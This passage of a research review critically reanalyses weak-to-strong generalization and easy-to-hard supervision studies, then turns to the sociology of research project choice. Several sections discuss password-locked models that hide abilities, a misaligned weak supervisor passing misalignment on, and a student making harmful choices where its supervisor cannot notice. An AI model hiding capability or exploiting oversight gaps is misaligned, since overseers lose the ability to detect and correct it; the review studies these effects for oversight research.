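The intervals around that share, the SGR, vary enormously. The table gives the results on hard test questions.

| Dataset | How the study defined difficulty | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
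|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1,588 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC | Thinking skill required | 1,588 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

Only the ARC result by school grade is precise enough to show that easy examples were nearly as good as hard ones. The StrategyQA interval includes both no recovery and full recovery. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but their p-value for MMLU and StrategyQA is .079. They also tested only whether the SGR differs from zero, so a low p-value shows that easy examples helped, but not how they compare with hard ones.

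In their results on the full ARC test set, randomly chosen examples raised accuracy by about 6 points, from 86% to 92%. With 3,521 questions and independent errors, the formula above would give an interval of about ±0.22 around an SGR of 1. The published interval for school grade is narrower, at ±0.09, most likely because the same model answered the same questions each time and made many of the same mistakes.

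On GSM8K, where the gap was about 51 points, the formula gives an interval of only ±0.06, but the published interval is ±0.39. Most of that width probably comes from the choice of the eight examples in the prompt. A group that ran each condition once could not detect this variation.

Another problem is that part of the large improvement on GSM8K may come from seeing how to lay out a solution, which easy examples can show as well as hard ones. Llama-2-70b solved under 5% of the problems without examples and 56% with eight, and eight examples are unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic.

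Hase and colleagues tested whether only the format of the examples matters, using MMLU and StrategyQA but not GSM8K. They wrote prompts with trivial questions in the right format, such as what people use to wash dishes. If only format mattered, these prompts would have worked as well as real examples. The best real prompt did significantly better than the other real prompts in three of four comparisons, so the content of the examples had some effect. In the same experiment, hard StrategyQA examples did not help Llama-2-70b at all, so there was no gap between the floor and the ceiling for an SGR to measure.

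They also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. The SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA but was lower on GSM8K. The size of the dataset, not computing power, limited them to 160 examples. MMLU had only 603 college questions, and they could not test on questions they had used for training.

Two of their other comparisons support easy data without using SGR. If hard examples cost twice as much to label as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy examples usually gave better accuracy on hard questions. On MMLU, easy examples with 10% wrong labels also did better than hard examples with 20% wrong labels. Unlike SGR, these comparisons don't require dividing by a small gap, and they are closer to the decision that someone collecting labels has to make.

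### Reward models and harder mathematics

With support from OpenAI's Fast Grants, Sun and colleagues built both their solver and their reward model from the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open-weight model for mathematics. The competition problems came from the MATH dataset, but its own solutions skip many steps, so the researchers trained on solutions written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT. People had marked each step of the GPT-4 solutions as right or wrong. The "easy human supervision" therefore came partly from a model much stronger than the student.

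Leaving the hard levels out of training lowered the solver's accuracy only slightly. With the GPT-4 solutions, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 25.6% of a 500-problem test after training on all five levels and 24.8% after training on levels 1 to 3. With the ChatGPT solutions, it solved 35.4% and 32.2%.

The reward model raised scores further. The larger solver scored 46.0% when it made 256 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, and 52.5% when the reward model weighted the answers from 1,024 attempts. Sun and colleagues report that the reward model's advantage over a plain majority vote was larger on the hard levels.

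They found the same pattern in programming, where the numbers for hard problems are easier to check. They trained a solver and a reward model on introductory exercises only, then tested them on 300 interview-level problems. With one attempt per problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver passed all the tests on 10 problems. When the reward model chose the best of 16 attempts, the number rose to 32. At least one of the 16 attempts was right for about 55 problems, so the reward model picked a correct program for more than half of the problems that had one. The rise from 10 to 32 is too large to be due to chance. On 100 competition-level problems, the number rose from 0 to 3, which shows very little.

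Reinforcement learning produced weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter solver using a reward model that had been trained only on solutions to easy problems. Overall accuracy rose from 19.8% to 29.4%, but converting the published percentages into numbers of problems shows that almost all of the gain came from the easy levels.

| Solver trained on GPT-4 solutions, levels 1–3 | Levels 1–3 (238 problems) | Levels 4–5 (262 problems) |
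|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67 solved (28.2%) | 32 solved (12.2%) |
| After reinforcement learning | 108 solved (45.4%) | 39 solved (14.9%) |

The gain of seven hard problems could be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about eight. With the ChatGPT solutions, the solver solved 23 more easy problems but only 3 more hard ones. Sun and colleagues emphasise that a model with easy supervision reached 34.0%, beating an earlier model with full supervision at 33.0%. These scores are averages over all difficulty levels, so they show that the reward model is useful but provide little evidence about hard problems.

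The same small numbers are too noisy to define a reliable ceiling. With plain fine-tuning on the GPT-4 solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 26 hard problems after training on all levels, 32 after training on easy ones and 34 after training on hard ones. These differences are about the size of one standard error, so the order could easily change in a repeat. That includes the apparent result that adding hard problems to the easy ones made the model worse at hard problems. An SGR calculated from these scores would therefore be meaningless.

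### Weaker transfer in later tests

Kordi and colleagues built their ten difficulty bins with a model from educational testing, which they fitted to the recorded answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each dataset:

$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

$\theta_j$ is the ability of language model $j$ and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Using only a quarter of the models hardly changed the order of questions by difficulty, and newer models from outside the sample also did worse on the bins rated harder.

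Researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on questions sorted into bins by difficulty, using one bin at a time. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions improved on neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded from about the middle of the difficulty scale onward. On ARC, training on any bin made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, models from the Qwen family showed moderate transfer and models from the Llama family showed almost none. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it lowered accuracy on the easy questions.

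Kordi and colleagues review other studies with similar findings. Ding and colleagues (2024) got the best results when training and test questions were equally difficult. Pikus and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning and got the largest gains from the hardest examples and minimal gains from easy ones.

Kordi and colleagues' results are noisy because they ran every experiment with a single random seed and split the questions into ten bins, which leaves few in each. An ARC bin has 117 questions, so at 75% accuracy the difference between two models' scores on it has a standard error of nearly 6 points if their errors are independent. For an MMLU-Pro bin of about 1,200 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. Single results on ARC are therefore hard to interpret, but the pattern on MMLU-Pro is more trustworthy. The decline with distance also recurred across model families and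 sizes, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall trend.

The conflict with Hase and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two studies report different quantities. Suppose a model scores 80% without training, 81% after training on hard questions and 80.8% after training on easy ones. Hase and colleagues would report an SGR of 0.8, which looks like strong transfer, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 0.8 points, which looks like none. Kordi and colleagues left out models trained and tested on the same bin, so their results lack the ceiling needed to calculate an SGR.

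Kordi and colleagues' models also had less to gain from fine-tuning, because they were instruction-tuned and already answered questions on request. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, which has only learned to predict text and can learn from a few examples what kind of answer to give. Further fine-tuning can harm an instruction-tuned model. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, and they had to substitute correct solutions that the models had written themselves. Some of the results below the untrained score may reflect this kind of damage, regardless of how difficult the training questions were.

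The later study's MATH experiments also don't directly test the claim by Sun and colleagues. All of its MATH problems are level 5, so even its easiest bin contains problems that Sun and colleagues counted as hard.

The definition of difficulty explains another part of the disagreement. Most human measures correlated with the model-based one at less than 0.3, although the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K reached 0.49. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth of ARC, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A person could easily label that question, so if a model trained on easier data got it wrong, that would not be a failure of human oversight.

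Separating these explanations would take an experiment that uses one set of questions with both kinds of rating, compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version, and trains by prompt as well as by fine-tuning. Each condition would need several seeds, and the results would have to include the untrained score and the ceiling as well as the ratio. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters would be large enough for a first attempt. It would be harder to get enough test questions that people find difficult. The MMLU set had 603, and after using some of them for training, Hase and colleagues could not show at the usual threshold that easy examples helped at all.

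## Experiments that test whether the analogy holds

Even a precisely measured PGR is of little use if the experiment differs from real oversight in a way that changes the result. When Burns and colleagues listed open problems for other researchers, they put this concern first, ahead of new training methods. They made six requests:

- Fix the two main disanalogies, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage.
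- Check that the disanalogies are not severe, for example by having third graders supervise the strongest current models.
- Extend the methods and results to complicated generative tasks, in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one.
- Find out whether a model trained on weak labels holds up under optimization pressure, for instance as the reward model in reinforcement learning.
- Test the conjecture that results from prompting will carry over to future models less well than results from fine-tuning.
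- Identify new or more specific disanalogies, and fix them.

The studies below make the most progress on the last request. Several groups found conditions, absent from the 2023 design, in which the student gains little or does worse than its supervisor. The studies cover the other requests less evenly.

### Errors that the student can copy

Burns and colleagues removed nearly all of the weak-to-strong effect by writing the supervisor's answer into every question. Two milder experiments in the same appendix help explain why.

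The first is the experiment on science questions, where the student averaged out random errors but hardly improved on a supervisor it could copy exactly. Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the copyable supervisor's labels. The student averaged out the random errors but learned the systematic ones, so its accuracy rose only to about what the supervisor's had been before the flips.

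The second experiment fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places. The errors were on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, on those where the strong ceiling was least sure, or on those it confidently got right. PGR varied widely across these sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors, and with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. So label accuracy alone does not determine PGR, and a small model that is as accurate as a person may still be a poor substitute for one.

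Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the errors that models make naturally. They measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the simplest version, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by using the probability each model gives to each option, rather than just its top answer.

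They paired four weak supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using a version of the confidence loss, for 180 runs in all. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterwards. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the PGR calculated from these averages is about 0.46.

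Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it probably reflects accuracy, since a student that starts well behind its supervisor has more to gain. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation fell to −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues point out that they have not shown cause and effect. To do so, they would have to make two models less alike without making either worse.

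Goel and colleagues also separated what the student already knew from what it learned from the supervisor. The student answered correctly on 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% is probably luck, because a second copy of the ceiling model would also get a few of those questions right. But if any of it does come from the supervisor, the strong ceiling is not a true maximum, and a PGR of 1 does not mean that the student has learned everything it could.

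In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that also applies to weak and strong models in the same experiment, newer pairs may show smaller gains. For oversight, the comparison between people and models is more important. Geirhos and colleagues devised the original measure to compare image classifiers with people, and reported in 2021 that classifiers trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. A group could repeat this for language models, using any dataset that records individual people's answers, to find out which small models make the most human-like errors.

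Another approach is to train the student to imitate a weaker model before the experiment starts. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password.

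That result is encouraging, but it depends on good demonstrations. Weak labels are a harder case. If they come from the same weak model that the student already imitates, the student already predicts them about as well as possible, so the training loss starts near its minimum and training on them does little to improve the student's answers. Any improvement would have to come from something else, such as a confidence loss. Using a password-locked model as the strong student would therefore be a much closer test of imitation saliency than writing the answer into the question.

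The supervisor's errors might also be deliberate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which proposes a new training method, warns that a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the student. The paper left this untested for lack of a dataset of malicious human labels. A group could run a rough version without one by training the weak supervisor on a public harmlessness dataset with the preferences reversed.

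### Abilities that nobody labelled

The 2023 paper's vision experiment, in which AlexNet supervises two DINO models, directly tests for pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues froze each DINO model and trained only a linear classifier on top, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet pictures. The larger model improved on AlexNet by 7.6 points and the smaller one by 4.1. The larger model's PGR was lower only because its ceiling was higher.

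Later work used the same models. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports PGR for a DINO student under several weak supervisors and finds that it depended on the capability gap between the two models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with AlexNet and the larger DINO model. The student scored 66.8%, compared with 54.9% for AlexNet and 74.5% for the ceiling. This gives a PGR of about 61%, 20 points above the original result for the same pair of models. The details of training clearly matter, but the basic effect is not in doubt.

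However, this check is less conclusive than it looks. DINO learned from ImageNet's own training pictures without their labels, but people had collected those pictures to illustrate a fixed list of categories, so the training data was already organised around them. A superhuman model's most important abilities may not correspond to any categories that people have sorted data into beforehand.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining the student needs. The strong students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which are copies that the developers of these open-weight models had saved during pretraining and published. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was reward modelling, on one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Yao and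 colleagues trained a linear layer on top of each frozen checkpoint and averaged the helpfulness results over five random seeds.

The earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Accuracy then rose, passed the supervisor's and levelled off. For Pythia, roughly the first 15 checkpoints did worse. Pythia's developers saved many checkpoints near the start, so the fifteenth comes after only 4,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 3% of the way through.

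A checkpoint's success also depended on how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance and predicted it better than the usual measure of pretraining progress.

Yao and colleagues support the result with a mathematical model in which learning a task means finding the right direction in a high-dimensional space. Noise prevents a student that starts in a random direction from finding the right one, even with correct labels. If pretraining has already brought the student close, training on weak labels moves it closer until the supervisor's systematic bias stops it. The proof only covers students that start very near the right direction, with a limit between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the model's activation function. In simulations, the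 student succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

These experiments show that pretraining is necessary in this setting, but not which part of it matters. Every checkpoint learned from human text, so a late one may succeed because it has better general representations or because it trained on more discussions of harmful requests. The pretraining data for both families is public, so a group could help separate these explanations by searching it for text that closely resembles the test questions and comparing checkpoints from before and after the model trained on that text. This would take far less compute than pretraining a new model without the text.

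### The conjecture about prompting

Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work best on tasks that are likely to appear in ordinary text. They compared the two methods on seven language tasks. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well as fine-tuned ones on many of the tasks. With weak labels, prompting worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was usually better than both.

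To test the conjecture, a group would have to repeat this comparison on tasks with different amounts of leakage. If Burns and colleagues are right, the advantage of prompting should shrink as leakage falls. Their vision experiment can't settle this because DINO does not take prompts, and neither can the other weak-to-strong experiments in this section, because they all trained the student or a classifier on top of it. Open pretraining data would help here too, because a group could sort existing test questions by how closely they match the training text, without training anything.

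### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the standard design, a random split gives the weak supervisor and the student the same kinds of questions, so the supervisor never labels anything unfamiliar. People who oversee superhuman models will not have that advantage, and many experts today don't have it either. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

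They simulated this problem by training AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures and having it label versions with 19 types of corruption. On 11 of these types, the DINO student did worse than AlexNet. They then used three datasets in which the data changes for more realistic reasons.

| Task | What changed | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
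| Animals in camera-trap photos | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The students recovered almost none of the gap on the last three tasks, although the ceilings show that the large model could have done far better. The comparison with ImageNet is loose because the tasks differ. The corrupted pictures are better evidence because the categories stay the same.

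The effect on text was weaker. Jeon and colleagues used Amazon reviews, with different reviewers in the supervisor's data and the student's. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, PGR fell from 31% without this change to 11% with it. But the student's gain over its supervisor barely changed, from 0.5 points to 0.4. PGR fell mainly because the gap to be recovered grew from 1.6 points to 4.0. With two Qwen models, PGR fell from 53% to 30% even though the gain rose from 0.9 points to 1.4. The runs with different reviewers also had more training examples, which may have hidden some of the harm. On the evidence so far, unfamiliar data can make weak-to-strong training fail on images, but on reviews it mostly reduces the share of the gap recovered.

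Jeon and colleagues also proposed a remedy, RAVEN, which uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. With three supervisors, it raised average PGR on the changed image tasks from 1.8% to 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for a plain average of the same supervisors. That still left more than four fifths of the gap unrecovered. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without using any correct answers.

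Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed a more specific version of the problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* A spurious correlation links the right answer to something irrelevant. For example, photographs usually show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background but then fail on a cow in the desert. Liu and colleagues call such exceptions the minority group. In their model, this group makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the weak supervisor's training data and a share $\eta_u$ of the data the supervisor labels for the student.

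They proved that if the two shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to do so however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows. Correcting a biased dataset can therefore make weak-to-strong training less effective. Suppose exceptions make up 5% of the supervisor's training data. If they also make up 5% of the student's data, the squared difference is zero. If a researcher balances the student's data so that exceptions make up 50%, the squared difference is about 0.2, and weak-to-strong training may stop working.

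The proof assumes a simplified form of regression in which both models could learn the task perfectly from enough data. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on synthetic data and on image benchmarks, including one that places birds against the wrong backgrounds. They also improved the results across ten pairs of models by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from that loss in the standard design, so a method that fails there may still help when the supervisor and student have different data.

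### A second goal that conflicts with the supervisor's

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) considers a student with two goals. A weak supervisor trains it to prefer harmless replies, while another part of its training rewards something that can conflict with harmlessness. This conflict will probably lead the student to make more harmful choices. The paper examines whether the student makes them where the supervisor could notice, or where the supervisor does not know the right answer.

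Yang and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of replies to train each model on correct labels, another 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing. Their reward-modelling experiments covered GPT-2 and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and their experiments on models that write replies went up to Llama 3 70B. They counted a case as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model preferred the harmless reply with more than 75% confidence. Among the cases that a student trained only for harmlessness got right and the student trained for two goals got wrong, their deception score is the share known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

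Such cases appeared in almost all the experiments, and the score rose as the capability gap between the two models grew. Adding an intermediate-sized model, which learned from the weak supervisor and then taught the strong student, lowered the score somewhat.

The word "deception" suggests more than the experiment can show, because the training objective can produce some of this pattern without any intent. In the simplest version, the student receives an extra reward for harmful predictions whenever it already leans that way. If $q$ is the weak supervisor's confidence that the harmless reply is better and $p$ is the student's, the loss on one example is

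$$L = \mathrm{CE}(p, q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, 0)\quad \text{when } p < 0.5$$

and only the first term applies otherwise. Setting the derivative to zero on the harmful side gives

$$p = \frac{q}{1+\alpha}$$

The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.6, a student that leans towards harm can settle at 0.4. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.9, the formula gives 0.6, which is on the harmless side, so training pulls the student back to the harmless answer. The dividing line is $q = 0.75$, the same threshold that Yang and colleagues used in their main results to count a case as known to the supervisor. So on the training examples, the loss itself tends to leave harmful answers where the supervisor is unsure. This calculation is only approximate because a real network learns from all its examples together.

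The deception score also has a base rate, which is the share of test cases that the strong model knows and the weak model does not. Suppose the test set has 4,000 cases and the strong model knows 1,000 that the weak model does not. If the new errors were spread evenly over the test set, the score would be 25%. A stronger student might know 1,600 such cases, which would raise the score to 40% even if the errors arose in the same way. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that stronger students exploit their supervisors, unless it rises faster than the base rate.

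The version with a less direct conflict is more informative. Yang and colleagues trained the student on weak harmlessness labels and 4,000 correct examples of helpfulness, with no explicit reward for harm, and the pattern still appeared. This setup is realistic because developers already train models to be both helpful and harmless. A model trained by a human supervisor would likewise favor a competing goal where the supervisor's labels are uncertain, and the supervisor would struggle to notice. PGR would not reveal the problem either, because it averages over all the test questions.

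Burns and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that a pretrained superhuman model would be highly capable but have no long-term goals, and so would not try to deceive anyone. These experiments do not test that assumption. The conflict in Yang and colleagues' experiments comes from the training data and the loss, not from goals the student already had.

### Written answers and optimization pressure

OpenAI's three original tasks required a model to classify, choose a chess move or compare two replies. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, wanted to move from such tasks to practical alignment problems. They used very small models. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on the safety and legal tasks, and the toxicity task used GPT-1 and GPT-2 models.

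Only the toxicity task involved judging what a model had written. The models continued pieces of text, and an automatic classifier rated the results. The average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues give the PGR as 0.373, but their own formula gives

$$\frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} = 0.627$$

The published figure is the part of the gap that remained, so the result was better than they reported.

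The safety task still asked the model for a yes-or-no classification, this time of whether a prompt was unsafe. The student scored 0.750, compared with 0.725 for its supervisor and 0.863 for the ceiling, a PGR of 0.181. When several weak supervisors voted on each label, the student improved slightly to 0.754, but PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor had improved more. The legal task was also classification, of whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The change of subject brought the experiment nominally closer to alignment, but two of the three tasks were still classification, the simplification that Burns and colleagues wanted to relax.

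Jeon and colleagues extended the test to written answers. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters judged pairs of replies, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on those judgements using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour preferred replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's replies, and the score was how often they won.

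| Supervisor trained on | Student trained on | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 22% |
| Summaries | Human-like conversation | 57.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 41% |

The student beat its supervisor each time, so weak-to-strong generalization also occurs when models write their answers. Training the supervisor on helpfulness instead of harmlessness made almost no difference, although those runs again had more data, about three times as much. The scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and a careful person might prefer different replies.

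Neither table measures optimization pressure in Burns and colleagues' sense. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary replies and still give high scores to some bad ones. Training a model against it tends to produce more of those bad replies as optimization increases. To test for this, a group could train a reward model on weak labels, use it to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and more replies, and have a more reliable judge score the chosen replies. If the judge's scores stopped rising while the reward model's kept going up, a high PGR would have been misleading.

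In their easy-to-hard work, Sun and colleagues similarly ranked up to 1,024 solutions with a reward model trained on easy problems, and accuracy improved. But that reward model had learned from correct labels, whereas weak labels contain systematic errors that optimization is likely to exploit. Picking among replies requires no extra training, so this request takes relatively little compute to meet.

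### Human supervisors

In all the experiments described so far, the weak labels came from a model or from a rule that the researchers applied. Human judgments mainly supplied the correct answers. In the helpfulness data that Jeon and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used, the human rater's preference counts as correct even when the rater is mistaken. Jeon and colleagues used several weak models to represent annotators with different backgrounds, but in most runs the models differed only in their random starting points, and they concede that this may not capture how real annotators differ.

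One exception is *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), which used people working under time limits as unreliable supervisors, alongside small models. A time limit is a practical way to weaken an adult's judgement, and it produces real human errors. This still differs from the third-grader test, because a hurried adult makes mistakes they could correct with more time, while a child may lack the concept altogether. Errors caused by a missing concept are closer to those people would make when supervising a superhuman model.

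In a useful first experiment, a group could collect labels from non-expert adults on a task where experts have established the answers, find a small model that matches their accuracy, and train one copy of the student on each set of labels. If the two students did equally well, the small model would be a reasonable substitute for a person on that task. If the student with human labels did worse, the difference would directly estimate how much the usual design overstates PGR. At the rates assumed earlier, 10,000 labels would cost about $1,700.

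### What the tests required

The table lists the main experiments and the difference from real oversight that each one addressed.

| Disanalogy | Study | Models used | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation saliency | Burns and colleagues | GPT-4 family | Almost no gap recovered when the question contains the supervisor's answer |
| Pretraining leakage | Burns and colleagues | AlexNet supervising DINO | 42% to 58% of the gap recovered without labels in pretraining |
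| Pattern of shared errors | Goel and colleagues | 1–3 billion parameters supervising 7–9 billion | Larger gains where the two models make different mistakes |
| Role of pretraining | Yao and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo, 1 billion supervising about 7 billion | Students fail at the earliest checkpoints and succeed later |
| Unfamiliar data | Jeon and colleagues | AlexNet and DINO; Llama and Qwen models | Student worse than supervisor on 11 of 19 image corruptions; weaker effect on text |
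| Spurious correlations | Liu and colleagues | Ten pairs of models | Gains shrink when the share of exceptions differs between the two datasets |
| Conflicting goals | Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 and OPT; Mistral and Llama models up to 70 billion | Some new errors fall where only the strong model knows the answer |
| Classification in place of alignment tasks | Ye and colleagues | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | Students improve on their supervisors, but two of three tasks are still classification |

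Most of these tests needed about as much computing as a variant paper. Under the earlier assumptions for an 8-billion-parameter student, Goel and colleagues' 180 student runs, 45 ceiling runs and small supervisors would take roughly 150 GPU-hours, or about $700, compared with $1,090 for a variant paper with five methods and three repeats. Jeon and colleagues' image experiments needed even less because they trained only a linear classifier on a frozen model, and one of Ye and colleagues' GPT-2 students would train in a few minutes.

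Yao and colleagues' study is the expensive exception. They report that it took months of cumulative computation, and renting one GPU for a month costs about $3,300 at the October 2026 price. But much of that computation only added detail. A group that used 20 of the 471 checkpoints would need about 4% of the computing and could still find the point at which the student overtakes its supervisor. Many groups would also be unable to run Yang and colleagues' largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, but Yang and colleagues had already found the same pattern with GPT-2 and OPT.

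The more important difference is what the researchers chose to vary. Someone writing a variant paper changes the loss or the way labels are combined, and can keep the data, the random split and the score. To test a disanalogy, the researcher has to decide which feature of human oversight is missing and find a way to build it in. Sometimes this took very little work. Jeon and colleagues mainly had to replace a random split with datasets whose two parts came from different sources. Liu and colleagues worked out a theory, and Yang and colleagues needed a second training goal and a new score, which required time and skill more than money.

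Some papers both test a disanalogy and propose a variant. Jeon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each showed that the standard method fails under a new condition, then proposed a training method to repair it. Papers that propose variants often acknowledge a disanalogy without testing it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes in its limitations section that its weak and strong models differ only in size, while future models may also differ in reasoning and planning. By 2025, open-weight models trained specifically to reason were available, so a group could have tested the difference in reasoning by using one as the student and an ordinary model of similar size as the supervisor.

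A lack of compute is a poor explanation for why most of the six requests remain unmet. A typical academic group has four GPUs, which is enough to run experiments on password-locked students, test reward models under increasing optimization pressure, and compare prompting with fine-tuning.

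## What research on science says about safe and risky topics

Most disanalogy tests need no more computing than a variant paper, so if researchers do favour variant papers, the reason is probably how they choose projects. Sociologists and economists have studied such choices for decades, mostly in biomedicine. They find that short projects with predictable results suit academic careers, even though riskier work tends to earn more recognition when it succeeds. The evidence that reviewers penalise novelty is mixed, and none of these studies is about weak-to-strong research.

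### Doable problems and standard packages

In the early 1980s many American cancer researchers switched to studying oncogenes, altered forms of normal genes that can make a cell cancerous. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, used interviews, laboratory observation and documents to explain why. Her explanation relies on the "doable problem", an idea from her 1987 article. A problem is doable if scientists can investigate it with existing techniques, their laboratory has the equipment and skills or can get them cheaply, and the result will satisfy the people the project depends on, such as funders and journals.

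Oncogene research offered such problems in a package of theory and method. The theory traced many kinds of cancer to one class of genes, and recombinant DNA technology let researchers isolate, copy and read those genes. By 1982 a laboratory manual gave recipes for the main procedures. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, and a non-profit collection sent out gene probes for little more than the cost of shipping. A laboratory that adopted the package no longer needed unusual skill or lengthy trial and error, because others had already made many of the decisions about materials and procedure.

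US National Institutes of Health funding for oncogene research grew quickly, from 54 projects and $5.5 million in 1983 to 648 projects and $103.2 million in 1987. The agency only created the category in 1983, so some of this growth may be existing work under a new label. A graduate student who had moved to oncogenes from immunology told Fujimura that the professor's advice was "There's the funding, go for it." A senior investigator said that a new assistant professor needs preliminary data to win a first grant, and so adds a small piece to a popular topic instead of attempting a fundamental problem.

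The weak-to-strong design has most of the same features. Burns and colleagues supplied an analogy with overseeing superhuman models, code, a score and a list of open questions. Open-weight models and public datasets filled the role of mail-order enzymes, and OpenAI's Fast Grants added funding. The 2023 experiment has served as what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called an "exemplar", a solved problem that later researchers copy when they approach new ones.

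A package of this sort makes variants easier to do than disanalogy tests, because a variant reuses the package's data, split and score. A researcher who replaces any of these has to justify and debug the replacement.

The parallel has limits. Cancer laboratories had to retrain staff and buy equipment, which gave them a reason to stay with oncogenes. A machine learning group invests far less in weak-to-strong experiments and can drop them after one paper. Fujimura also studied only one case, in which the package spread, so we can't tell from her account how often good packages fail to spread. Popular topics can also be important. J. Michael Bishop, one of the oncogene researchers she quotes, shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1989.

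### What risky work earns

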